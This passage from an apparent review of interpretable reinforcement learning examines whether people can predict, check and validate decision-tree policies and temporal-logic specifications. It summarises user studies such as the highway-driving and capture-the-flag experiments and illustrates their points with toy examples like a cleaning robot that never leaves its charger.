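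*Hard to Explain* (2024) proves a related result for explanations restricted to realistic inputs. If a network is used to classify inputs as realistic, many questions about a tree become as hard to answer as the same questions about a network. The tree alone is still easy to analyse, but answering these questions also requires analysing the network that classifies the inputs.

### Which safety claims need a reader?

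The engineer's property forbids the lander from thrusting down near the ground but doesn't require it to land, so a lander that hovers until its fuel runs out satisfies it. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, explain that asking a system to behave "as desired" is ambiguous until someone defines the system's possible states and writes the requirement in a formal language. Their example is an office robot that must keep visiting two offices, stay out of the conference room when it is busy, and eventually visit the break room. In their logic, "eventually" sets no deadline, so the robot would meet that last requirement even if it took ten years to reach the break room.

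This is why a machine can check a policy that people cannot understand. Verification determines whether the policy has a stated property. Validation, which means judging whether that property captures what users want, still needs people, and they can get it wrong.

A reader can notice a flaw that nobody was looking for, as Delfosse and colleagues did with the Pong agent that followed its opponent's paddle. A solver could easily have found states in which moving only the opponent's paddle changes the action, but only if someone had thought to look for them. Once a reader notices such a flaw, a machine can check whether it occurs elsewhere in the tree.

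A machine alone can check that the policy never takes a certain action in a precisely defined set of states, and an unreadable tree is a good choice for this. Checking that the craft always lands safely also requires a trustworthy model of the physics, and a small network with a good verifier may work as well as a tree. No list of proofs can show that the policy has no other dangerous behaviors, because the danger may be one that nobody listed. People who understand the whole policy have a better chance of noticing it, although they could miss it too.

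Some safety claims are about people, and no proof about the tree can establish them. For example, if a safety plan relies on an operator taking over before the lander makes a mistake, the operator has to be able to predict the policy's next action in the time available.

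## How can human understanding of a policy be tested?

Suppose the lander's safety plan relies on an operator who has read its policy and will take over before the lander makes a mistake. The designers can check this by showing operators some situations and asking what the lander will do next. Researchers who build trees and programs often skip such tests. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that many researchers simply claimed that a class of models was interpretable and then looked for the best model within it.

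### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is. In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real job or part of it. For the lander, trained operators could supervise simulated descents with and without being shown the policy, and the designers could count how many bad thrusts they prevent. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend using explanations written by people as a baseline. A five-minute briefing from an engineer might help operators more than any tree. These experiments give the strongest evidence, but experts are scarce and expensive.

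A human-grounded evaluation uses a simplified task, so people without special training can take part. This makes it easier to recruit enough participants and to vary one thing at a time, such as the time allowed for an answer. However, the simplified task may leave out whatever makes the real one difficult.

In a functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers compute a proxy metric, such as the number of nodes, instead of testing people, and treat a better value as a sign that the model is easier to understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the metric or the model class. They also ask that the claim match the evaluation. By that standard, researchers who halve the number of nodes in a tree need human participants to claim that it is easier to understand and not just smaller.

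### What should people be asked to do?

The original lander policy thrusts down if the craft is rising at 0.5 metres per second or more, and thrusts up if it is descending faster than 1 metre per second. Between those velocities, it coasts at heights up to 3 metres and thrusts down above that. Several tests can show whether someone understands this policy.

The simplest test is to ask a reader to predict the policy's next action. If the craft is 2 metres up and descending at 0.5 metres per second, the reader should say that it will coast. A correct answer shows that the reader can follow the tree's path for this state, but not that they have noticed the policy pushing the craft downward after a bounce. If the examiner hides the tree before asking, the task also tests the reader's memory, which matters for an operator who has no time to consult the tree.

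A what-if question gives the reader a state and an action and asks what would have to change for the policy to act differently. To say when the coasting craft would thrust up, the reader has to find another leaf and see that the descent speed must exceed 1 metre per second. This tests how the decision depends on the inputs, but only around one state. If the question doesn't ask for the exact threshold, a reader may guess the answer from general knowledge, since a lander that is falling too fast should brake.

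The examiner can also plant an error, for example by swapping "coast" and "thrust down" in the two leaves that depend on height, and ask whether anything is wrong. To find the error, a reader has to compare the policy with an idea of what it should do, so this task comes closest to validation. Some of the policies must contain no errors, because otherwise a reader could get a perfect score by reporting an error in every policy. Even a good result may overstate how well readers find errors in ordinary work, where nobody tells them that there may be one.

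Another task is to ask the reader to change the policy, such as by making the craft coast instead of thrusting down at or below 2 metres. The reader has to work out which of the tree's tests to edit. A solver can check the answer by comparing the edited tree with a correct one in every state. But a reader can fail through clumsy programming despite understanding the policy, or succeed without understanding the parts they left alone.

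None of these tasks requires the reader to predict behaviour over time. To test that, the examiner could describe a craft at rest 4 metres up and ask how fast it will be moving when it reaches the ground. The reader would have to combine the policy with the physics, as with the failing cart-pole program, so a wrong answer might come from misunderstanding either one.

People seem to think about an agent's current action in terms of its future ones. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 participants watched agents play the strategy game *StarCraft II*, predicted their next actions and explained the behaviour in their own words. Most of the 240 explanations referred to a future action that depended on the current one, such as training soldiers so that the agent could attack later. Testing only whether people can predict the next action would not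 show whether such an explanation is right. Asking people to explain the behaviour in their own words can reveal more, but someone has to judge their explanations.

### How to score the answers

Suppose a policy pushes left in 80% of the test states. A person who has never seen the policy can score 80% by always answering "left". A reader who scores 85% has therefore closed only a quarter of the gap between this guess and a perfect score. In general, if the reader's accuracy is a and the accuracy of the best constant guess is b, the share of the gap closed is

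(a − b) / (1 − b) = (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.25.

Even this small gain may be luck. A person who always answers "left" has a 41% chance of getting at least 17 of 20 randomly chosen states right (85%), but only about a 4% chance of reaching 85% on 200 states. An examiner can also choose equal numbers of left and right states, so that a constant guess scores 50%, but the result then no longer measures how often the reader would be right in normal operation.

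Common sense can also inflate scores. Most people would guess that a controller pushes the cart towards the side the pole leans to, and they would usually be right. But the linear cart-pole rule pushes the other way when the pole is already swinging back fast enough. Questions about those states can show whether readers understand the rule or are relying on common sense. The examiner can measure the effect of common sense by asking people to predict the policy's actions before showing them the policy.

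Researchers should measure response time, confidence and preference as well as accuracy, and report each separately, because a single combined score would hide differences that matter to designers. If one format lets people answer correctly 95% of the time in a minute and another 85% of the time in five seconds, an auditor should use the first, but the lander's operator may need the second. Confidence matters because people decide when to double-check an answer by how sure they feel. A reader who is wrong in 20% of cases but knows which ones are doubtful is safer than one who is wrong in 10% and certain every time. Preference affects whether people will use a format at all, but it isn't evidence that they use it correctly.

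### Cart-pole policies with 15 readers

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) compared a decision tree, a decision list and a simplified neural network as cart-pole policies. A decision list is a tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an action and every "no" leads to the next test. In an online questionnaire, 15 participants traced what each policy would do in five states, then rated statements such as "I understand the behavior represented within the model" on a scale from 1 to 7. Silva and colleagues also timed the participants.

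Participants rated both the tree and the list well above the network and finished faster with them. The differences are too large to put down to chance, even with so few people. Silva and colleagues used the ratings to test interpretability and the times to test efficiency, but they don't report how many predictions were correct. The results therefore show that people felt they understood the tree and the list better and worked faster with them, but not that they predicted the actions more accurately.

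The network is also an odd comparison. Silva and colleagues made its weights binary to spare participants difficult arithmetic, and it had no activation functions, the steps such as ReLU that turn neurons on and off. Without these, a network's layers reduce to one weighted sum for each action. With two actions, the policy amounts to one oblique test, like the linear cart-pole rule. According to Silva and colleagues' appendix, even the full version had no hidden layer. Participants who saw that version afterwards said they would have given up on it. They might have found the same policy much easier as a single formula than as a diagram full of connections. The study supports trees over this way of presenting a linear policy, but it didn't test a network with thousands of ReLUs, which would be too large to trace by hand.

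It was also easy to produce readable policies for cart-pole. Silva and colleagues first trained soft trees, then converted them by keeping one input in each test and one action in each leaf. On cart-pole, this reduced the tree's average reward only from 500 to 499.5, although the list's fell to 414.4. In Lunar Lander, converting the tree reduced its reward from 97.9 to −88. People might have been able to follow that converted tree too, but it was no longer a good policy.

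### A highway policy in four formats

*Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) reports a much larger experiment that measured prediction directly. It recruited 231 crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The policy drives a simulated car along a three-lane highway with other traffic. It is a complete tree of depth three, so it has seven tests and eight leaves. Tambwekar and Gombolay took it from a collection of 200 policies that people had specified themselves, none of which was larger.

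Each participant saw the policy in one of four formats:

- a tree diagram;
- a paragraph of text generated from the tree by a template;
- a modified text with simpler wording and indentation;
- a program made of if-else statements.

All four formats contained the same rules, so differences between the groups should reflect presentation rather than behaviour.

Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car driving. They then saw four eight-second clips and, for each, chose what the car would do next from five options. The options described several actions together, such as moving right and speeding up, so the task went a little beyond predicting a single action. Participants also rated their confidence. After receiving the policy, they answered the same four questions again. Their first answers measured what they could predict from the videos and their knowledge of driving alone.

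Each answer is given with a confidence from 0.2 to 1, which is added to the person's total if the answer is right and subtracted if it is wrong. The main score is the total after seeing the policy minus the total before. Suppose someone starts with two right and two wrong answers, all at confidence 0.6, for a total of 0. After seeing the policy, they get three right at 0.8 and one wrong at 0.4, for a total of 2.4 − 0.4 = 2, so their score is 2 − 0 = 2.

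This score can rise even if a person's predictions don't improve. Someone who answers all four questions correctly both times, but moves from the lowest confidence to the highest, goes from 0.8 to 4, for a score of 3.2. Someone who improves from two correct answers to three, always at confidence 0.4, scores only 0.8. Tambwekar and Gombolay also report the number of correct answers.

| Measure | Result |
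|---|---|
| Correct answers with the policy | Tree ahead of modified text by 1.26 and of basic text by 1.14, out of 4 |
| Score including confidence | Tree ahead of modified text by 2.52, program by 1.41 |
| Perceived usefulness | Modified text rated above tree and program |
| Ease of use | Tree and both texts rated above program |
| Intention to use | Modified text rated above program |
| Trust | No clear difference |

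People predicted the car's behaviour better with the tree but considered the modified text more useful. If the designers had asked only which format people found more useful, they would have chosen the text, even though it was worse for predicting the car's behaviour.

Programs improved the combined score more than the modified text did, even though participants rated them the hardest format to use and one person called the program "functionally useless". That score includes confidence, and the reported advantages in correct answers are for the tree alone, so it is unclear how much better people predicted with programs.

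In half of the experiment's conditions, the car crashed at the end of the opening video, and in the other half it reached a finish line. The same policy drove the car in both. Participants who saw the crash had a worse attitude to the system, but their understanding scores were not measurably different.

### Did the tree help people without computing experience?

Tambwekar and Gombolay found that computing experience shifted the results in favour of trees and programs over text. *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022), an earlier account of the experiment, reports an estimate that people with little computing experience gave 1.01 more correct answers with the modified text than with the tree. This seems to contradict the tree's overall lead of 1.26.

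The two figures can't both be simple averages. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computing experience. If the modified text had beaten the tree by about one question among everyone else, the tree would have had to win by about ten questions among those 46 to lead by 1.26 overall, and the test had only four questions. The figures are probably terms in one regression, with the second adjusting the first for people with little experience. In that case, the tree's lead among those people would be 1.26 − 1.01, or about a quarter of a question, over the modified text and about a tenth of a question over the basic text. On the combined scores, the tree's lead would fall from 2.52 to 0.36 and the program's would disappear.

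If this reading is right, the tree's clear advantage is mainly limited to a fifth of the participants, or about a dozen people for each format. The finding that trees help people predict a policy would then apply mostly to those who already know how to read such diagrams. Participants also rated their own experience, which Tambwekar and Gombolay suggest replacing with a short competency quiz. Giving participants a few minutes of training in reading trees would also be useful, because an operator would certainly receive some.

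The preference for text may not be general either. In *Why?* (2021), all ten participants preferred PolicyExplainer, a tool that explains an agent's behaviour visually, to text explanations. Several complained that the text was verbose or took too much effort. Tambwekar and Gombolay's participants did prefer text, but the researchers had simplified it. Whether people prefer text evidently depends on who wrote it and what they compare it with.

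The main experiment in *Distal Explanations* measured prediction and satisfaction separately. Its 90 participants saw agents fight an opponent, carry out a search and rescue, or build something with a person. The tested method represents the agent's policy as a decision tree and generates explanations from it. These explanations produced better results than two other kinds. Participants received the generated explanations, however, so the experiment is weaker evidence about reading the tree itself. *Distal Explanations* also notes that earlier work had described tree policies as more interpretable without testing them on people.

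### Evidence from tables, trees and rules

Researchers have tested people more often on models that classify separate cases, such as loan applications, than on policies. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, which list the outcome for each possible combination of conditions, with binary trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules. Business students who had never used any of these formats had to classify a case, check whether a model agreed with a statement, and decide whether two models were equivalent. The last two tasks require more than following one path through a model.

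The students were most accurate, fastest and most confident with tables, and they also found tables easiest to use, so preference and performance don't always conflict. The result also weakens the common assumption that a tree is the natural format for a readable model. A small tree can be rewritten as a table without changing any decisions, and that might have made it easier for these students to use.

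The order of rules can matter as well. In a decision list, the fifth rule applies only if the first four don't, so a reader has to keep those four in mind. In a decision set, each rule applies independently. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018) describes an experiment in which people understood decisions faster and more accurately with decision sets than with decision lists. Lists for policies can also contain tests that no state can reach because earlier rules cover every case. Silva and colleagues' full list for Lunar Lander has many such tests, and they removed redundant tests before printing the policies in the main part of their paper.

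In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) collected answers to 98 questions about trees from 69 people, including beginners and experts in data analysis. The main tasks included classifying a case, explaining a decision and checking a claim about the tree. The researchers recorded correctness, time and perceived difficulty. They had each person work with many trees because people differed so much in speed and skill that comparisons between groups would have been unreliable.

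The difficulty of answering a question about a decision tree depended most on what Piltaver and colleagues call question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf a person needs to reach to answer. Question depth mattered more than the number of leaves or the depth of the whole tree, so the same tree can be easy for one question and hard for another. For example, in a chain of tests for 15 alarms, a question about the first alarm needs one test, while a question about the last may need all 15.

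This idea came partly from a 2014 review by Freitas of the strengths and weaknesses of five kinds of model, including trees. Piltaver and colleagues classify that review as expert judgement and chose to test users instead. They also improved on an earlier experiment in which 50 students said which of two models was easier to understand. The students tended to find more complex models harder, but nobody checked whether they could use the simpler ones correctly.

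### Do clear models help people catch mistakes?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people catch more errors when they can see how a model works, in a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. The model predicted the prices of New York apartments from either two or eight inputs. Some participants saw its formula, while others saw only the inputs and the predicted price.

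People who saw the formula with two inputs were better at predicting the model's output. But showing the formula made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, such as a price that was far too high for a small apartment with an unusual number of bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra detail overloaded people. The difference disappeared when a message drew attention to the unusual inputs.

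These experiments used price predictions, and a policy might give different results. They still show that a reader who scores well on prediction won't necessarily spot errors. A person busy checking whether a car's speed is above a threshold may not ask whether the car should be accelerating at all. To claim that readable policies help people catch mistakes, researchers have to plant some mistakes and count how many of them readers find.

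### What do small policies tell us about large ones?

The highway policy had 15 nodes, and Piltaver and colleagues' trees had between 3 and 11 leaves, but VIPER's tree for Atari *Pong* has 385 leaves and its tree for the half-cheetah has 4,879. The highway policy may also have been easier to understand than a distilled tree of the same size, because people had written it with tests that made sense to them.

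Action prediction might not show that the *Pong* tree is hard to understand. Finding an action takes at most 16 comparisons. If a person gets each comparison right 99% of the time, and the comparisons are independent, they will get all 16 right 85% of the time, and all three on a path in the highway policy 97% of the time. An experiment could therefore find that people predict the actions of a tree with hundreds of leaves only slightly less accurately than those of a tree with eight, even though nobody could say what the larger tree does overall.

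Questions about the whole policy would probably show a much larger difference. If a question requires all 384 tests in the *Pong* tree, a reader with the same error rate has about a 2% chance of completing them without a mistake. Many of those mistakes would be harmless, but the reader wouldn't know which ones.

The best format for a small policy may be a poor one for a large policy. A table for three yes-or-no conditions has eight entries, but a table for 12 can have 4,096. A text description with one sentence per leaf would need 385 sentences for *Pong*. Huysmans and colleagues' result in favour of tables and the highway participants' preference for text might both reverse well before policies reach these sizes.

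Participants in the highway experiment took 18 minutes on average, but Tambwekar and Gombolay acknowledge that people might adapt to a format with several days of practice. Expertise doesn't guarantee that an explanation helps, however. Tambwekar and Gombolay also cite a study of neurologists in which more explainable methods could disrupt the doctors' own decision-making, which an experiment with online workers would not have revealed.

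Researchers could test understanding directly by distilling the same network into trees of, say, 15, 63, 255 and 769 nodes and giving each tree to a separate group of trained readers. Each group would predict actions, answer questions about the whole policy and look for planted errors within a fixed time. The researchers would also have to report how well each tree performs, because the smaller ones may play badly. If people given the largest tree still predicted single actions correctly but found no more errors than they would by guessing, the experiment would show that people can follow a policy without being able to check it.

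## Can people tell whether readable rules are safe?

Suppose a cleaning robot follows two rules. If its battery is below 20%, it drives to the charger, or keeps charging if it is already there. Otherwise, it drives towards the nearest dirt. Each step of driving uses 1% of the battery, and each step of charging adds 1%. Anyone who has read the rules can predict the robot's next action, but it is harder to see that the robot may never clean the floor. If it starts at the charger with 18%, it charges for two steps and leaves with 20%. After one step of driving it is at 19%, so it turns round and arrives back with 18%. If the nearest dirt is more than one step away, the robot repeats these four steps forever.

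Each of these actions looks sensible. As with the failing cart-pole program, a reader can find the fault only by working through several steps, so someone could predict every action correctly without noticing it.

Small errors also add up over time. If a reader predicts each of a policy's actions correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of predicting all 20 steps of a sequence correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Real errors may not be independent. If 95% of readers understood the policy perfectly and the rest were wrong at every step, the accuracy per step would be the same, but 95% of readers would get the whole sequence right. One mistake can also lead to others, because a reader who gets an action wrong will picture the robot in the wrong place, and may then apply the rules correctly to a situation the robot isn't in.

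Judging safety is harder still, because it involves more than one sequence. To be sure the robot never gets stranded with an empty battery, a reader has to consider every starting position and every arrangement of dirt.

### Signal temporal logic

Engineers can state requirements about behaviour over time in a temporal logic, like the one used earlier for the office robot. Signal temporal logic, or STL, adds measured quantities and time limits. A requirement for the cleaning robot could be:

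G[0,200](battery > 0) ∧ F[0,200](dirt = 0)

G stands for "globally", F for "finally" and ∧ for "and". The formula means that the battery stays above zero at every step from 0 to 200, and that at some step in that period there is no dirt left. The robot that keeps returning to its charger meets the first requirement but not the second.

The formula constrains the robot's trajectory, the sequence of states it passes through. It is not a policy, because it doesn't specify which action to take in each state, and very different policies can satisfy it. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) gives an example on a grid with holes. The agent must reach a goal, avoid the holes and, if it ever enters a square marked "act", later visit one marked "reset". Two paths satisfy this specification in eight moves. One enters "act" and then "reset", while the other never enters "act" and so doesn't need to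 visit "reset".

To validate a specification, a person has to judge whether every trajectory it allows is acceptable. The cleaning robot's formula allows it to finish the floor and then stop in a doorway with 1% of its battery left. If its owner expects it to return to the charger, the specification is invalid, even though it is short and easy to read. One unacceptable trajectory is enough to reject a specification, but a person can only confirm that it is valid by ruling out all such trajectories.

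### Who had tested the claim?

Many researchers have described formal specifications as interpretable. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for the evidence by searching a database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with words such as "interpretable". Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people could interpret the specifications. Three of these cited social science in support, but none built that research into its method. None of the 25 tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

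Some of the same group later looked at explainable AI as a whole in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). They found 18,254 papers and counted 128 with a human study, or 0.7%. The true share is probably much higher, because they looked for studies only in the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Their list left out "user study", so they would have missed papers that used only that phrase. They also cite two smaller reviews, which found tests with users in about a fifth of 300 papers and in 8 of 25 papers on explainable reinforcement learning. The result for temporal logic is more reliable, because Siu and colleagues scored each of its 25 papers individually, but it comes from one narrow search.

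Researchers still make such claims. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) presents a method that learns signal temporal logic (STL) formulas from wireless network measurements. Its conclusion describes the formulas as specifications that network operators can "validate, understand, and act upon". The experimental results in that conclusion are about the formulas' accuracy, diversity and complexity.

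### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and colleagues tested the claim on 62 adult volunteers from the general public and from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses mathematics to specify and prove properties of systems. Thirteen of the 62 were familiar with formal methods.

The participants judged plans for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team has to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never move. Each question showed a starting position and an STL specification for the blue team's plans, and offered three answers:

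- The specification is valid, because every plan that meets it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can meet it.
- It is invalid, because some plans that meet it lose.

After instructions and practice questions with feedback, each person answered 30 questions drawn at random from 60. They received $5, plus 67 cents for each correct answer, and the best scorer could earn another $25. The specifications appeared in three formats: the raw formula, indented English text in place of the symbols, and a decision tree of the statements.

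On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 questions right, or 45%. That is better than the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three answers, but no better than always answering "valid", which would score about 50% because half of the 60 specifications were valid.

Participants usually approved a specification, whether it was valid or allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. They suggest that participants may have stopped once they found one winning plan, instead of considering every plan. Similarly, someone reading the cleaning robot's formula might imagine the robot cleaning the floor and driving back to its charger, and approve the formula without noticing that it doesn't require the return. Wrongly approving a dangerous specification is a worse error for safety than wrongly rejecting a safe one, because it could cause an accident rather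 than just waste time.

People who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but the link was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.28 (1 would mean that greater familiarity always went with a higher score). They were also very confident both when they were right and when they were wrong, so they couldn't use their confidence to decide which answers to recheck. Participants without this background were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. The familiar group had only 13 people, so these results give reason for caution about experts but are not precise.

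The format made no clear difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the text. People in the highway experiment similarly found the modified text more useful than the tree. Complexity had no significant effect either. But the specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols, and participants made slightly more mistakes on the more complex ones, so size may still matter.

### Does it help to work through examples?

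In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's judgement with active learning, in which students work on problems instead of only reading or listening. They used a simpler game in which one blue agent has to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Each participant judged ten specifications, this time choosing only between valid and invalid.

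A control group answered directly. The other two groups first had to draw three trajectories that met the specification and won if they wanted to answer "valid", or one that met the specification but lost if they wanted to answer "invalid". For one of these two groups, software rejected any trajectory that broke the specification, while the other got no such feedback.

The control group was right 62% of the time, the group without feedback 66%, and the group with feedback 67%, for an overall accuracy of 65%. All three groups did better than the 50% expected from random guessing, but the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance. The two groups that drew trajectories took 36 and 40 minutes on average, compared with 20 for the control group.

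Hurley and colleagues recruited 55 people, but the main comparison left out four who thought aloud during the task and eight who gave up. That leaves 43, although the figures printed with the main statistical test imply 45. Excluding the people who gave up probably makes the method look better than it would be in practice, because an operator who gives up has not checked anything.

Hurley and colleagues correctly report no evidence of an improvement, but their groups were too small to rule out a useful benefit. The group with feedback scored 5 percentage points above the control group, with a rough 95% confidence interval of −6 to 16 points for the difference.

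The exercise may also have encouraged participants to look for wins instead of failures. A participant who believed that a specification was valid only had to draw three winning trajectories, which were no evidence that every other permitted trajectory would win too. In the group without feedback, 34% of the trajectories broke the specification. But when the specification was invalid, participants who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn trajectories that obeyed it, so they could follow the constraints and still miss the loophole. One participant used the more promising strategy of imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and checking whether the specification would prevent it.

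Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications, so they did not clearly reproduce the affirmation bias. Siu and colleagues found some support for the bias when they reanalysed an earlier experiment in which students and researchers judged whether a trajectory satisfied a formula. In some groups, people had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match.

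### Is 65% better than 45%?

The two averages don't show that people got better at validation between 2023 and 2024, because a guess is more likely to be right when there are only two answers to choose from.

| | 2023 experiment | 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 62 | 55 |
| Specifications per person | 30 | 10 |
| Symbols per specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
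| Average accuracy | 45% | 65% |
| Accuracy from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Share of the gap to 100% closed | 18% | 30% |

The last row shows the scores rescaled so that random guessing is 0% and a perfect score is 100%. On this scale, the second group's lead shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12. The two groups also had different games, instructions and specifications, so the remaining lead doesn't show that the second group understood STL better. Neither group's score would be good enough for a person who has to approve a robot's behaviour.

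### Which part of the task is hard?

People without training in logic can understand simple statements about behaviour over time. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested this with ASQ-IT, a tool for finding video clips of a simulated car. Users choose a start, an end and a constraint from menus, for example to find clips in which the car moves from the top lane to the bottom lane while staying behind another car. The tool translates these choices into temporal logic. After about ten minutes of training, participants matched such queries to clips or written descriptions. On four of the six questions, about 90% of participants picked the right answer from four options. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from misunderstanding the constraint, which people often ignored. However, participants only had to recognise one behaviour,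 not judge everything that a specification allows.

In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues compared several tasks using linear temporal logic, which has no measured quantities, and a version of it for sequences that end. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers.

| Task | Students taught the logic (two classes) | Researchers | Novices (two rounds) |
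|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether one sequence satisfies a formula | 2%, 3% | 8% | 27%, 20% |
| Describe a formula in English | 16%, 16% | 20% | 48%, 39% |
| Write a formula from English | 21%, 25% | 34% | 66%, 63% |

The researchers had come to a symposium on the subject, and many had only 15 minutes, so they may have rushed. The groups also answered different sets of questions, which makes comparisons between columns unreliable. But every group found it easiest to check a single sequence and hardest to write a formula.

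A specification can allow more than its author intended. In one common mistake, 14 people who were asked to write "red is on exactly once" wrote a formula that means "at some point red is on, and it stays off from the next step". This formula doesn't stop red from being on earlier, so a sequence in which red is on only at steps 1 and 3 satisfies it. Someone who checks the formula against a sequence with a single red light will see nothing wrong. To find the mistake, they have to think of a sequence that should fail and notice that the formula accepts it.

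### How far do the experiments apply?

Most participants in the two validation experiments were new to formal methods, and all had only a short introduction to an artificial game. A trained operator would know the machine and have some idea of how often its specifications contain mistakes. They would also have more at stake than a few dollars, and Siu and colleagues suggest that the prospect of a loss might motivate people differently from a bonus.

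In the second experiment, the specifications gave positions as grid coordinates, so participants had to compare the numbers with the map to find out whether the agent would stay away from the red players. The designers chose coordinates because "always stay more than two squares from a red player" would have made the answer too obvious. An engineer who states distances directly, as that rule does, could reasonably expect readers to do better.

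In other ways, the games were easier than real work. The red players never moved, the specifications were short, and the goal was clear enough that a computer could have checked it without human help. Hurley and colleagues needed such a goal to score the answers. It stood in for wishes that are hard to write down, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists", which they expect people to find harder to validate. This is plausible, but a person who knows roads well might notice a danger to cyclists more readily than a loophole in an unfamiliar game.

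Siu and colleagues do not use their 45% figure to predict how people would perform with real robots. Siu went further, telling MIT News that formal specifications are not interpretable for "anything close to practical system validation". The experiment is good evidence against assuming that people can validate a specification just because it is written in logic. It is much weaker evidence about engineers who have practised this task for months, because no such group took part.

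### What might help people find the loopholes?

Siu and colleagues propose showing readers several specifications and asking them to choose the valid one, so that they can't simply approve what is in front of them. The researchers also suggest showing examples of the behaviour beside each specification, rewriting specifications in equivalent forms that are easier to use, and training people to look for violations, as auditors do. Hurley and colleagues add that lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who already look for cases that obey the rules but defeat their purpose, might be better at this than experts in logic.

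They also suggest having software find borderline cases. STL can measure the margin by which a trajectory satisfies a formula, called its robustness. If the cleaning robot's battery gets as low as 60% but no lower, the trajectory satisfies "battery > 0" with a margin of 60. If it falls to 1%, the margin is 1. Software could search for varied trajectories with small margins and show them to the owner, who might then see the robot stop in a doorway with an almost empty battery. However, a small margin doesn't guarantee that a trajectory is interesting, and the search could miss unwelcome behavior that isn't borderline, such as the robot stopping in the doorway with 60% left.

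The 2024 experiment partly tested adding examples, but participants had to draw their own. Later work has produced tools that could help, but there is less evidence about how people use them. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method for learning a specification from a teacher, who labels sequences of events and answers questions in ordinary language. The "distinguishing queries" in its title tell candidate specifications apart. For the cleaning robot, such a query could show the robot stopping in the doorway, which one candidate allows and another forbids. The owner would then only have to judge one case, which people do fairly well. The paper leaves a study with human users to future work.

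*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes having a language model explain each part of a formula, and discusses drawing formulas as timelines so that people without training can check them. Participants in the 2023 experiment preferred English text to formulas but were not measurably more accurate with it, so a tool like this needs to be tested to see whether it helps users find more errors.

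Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, showed participants incorrect demonstrations of a robot's behaviour on a grid and had them correct the actions. The results suggest that correcting these mistakes, together with explaining their reasoning aloud, helped participants remember the policy. But they learned from demonstrations rather than written rules, and they had to predict what the robot would do, not judge whether it was safe.

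### Do the results apply to trees and programs?

The decision trees in the 2023 experiment tested statements about whole trajectories rather than the current state, so they were not policies. The lack of a difference between formats therefore doesn't contradict the highway experiment, in which a tree helped people predict what a car would do. Neither validation experiment included a neural network, so neither shows that a network would be as easy to check as a specification.

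A policy is easier to check than a specification in one respect. If the environment is predictable, a tree or program produces only one trajectory from each starting state, which a reader can work out step by step, while a specification may allow thousands. But to work out that trajectory, the reader needs to know how each action changes the state, whereas a specification describes the trajectory directly.

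In both cases, a reader who wants to confirm that something never happens has to look for exceptions. People reading a policy could plausibly also find one run that goes well and stop there, but these experiments don't show this, because nobody in them had to validate a tree or program that chooses actions.

Researchers could test this with the cleaning robot. One group of readers would get the original rules, and another would get a corrected version in which the robot stays on the charger until its battery reaches 80%. Both groups would know how driving and charging affect the battery, and would say whether the robot will always clean a small room. The researchers could also ask half the readers of each version to describe a situation in which the robot fails, or to explain why there isn't one. If these readers found the fault in the original rules more often than the other readers did,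 without reporting imaginary faults in the corrected ones, adding this request would be an easy way to improve safety checks.

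## Can understandability be scored without people?

Participants in the highway experiment spent an average of 18 minutes on one small policy. Kohler and colleagues produced about 40,000 policies for their 2025 comparison of policy classes. Showing each one to ten people for 18 minutes would take 120,000 hours of participants' time. Researchers who compare policies on this scale therefore use proxy metrics, which a computer can calculate without people. A proxy is useful only if it ranks policies roughly as human readers would, and checking that takes at least one experiment with people.

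### What do node counts miss?

The usual proxy for understandability is the number of nodes in a tree or parameters in a network. Kohler and colleagues object that a person working out one action follows a single path through a tree and never uses most of its nodes.

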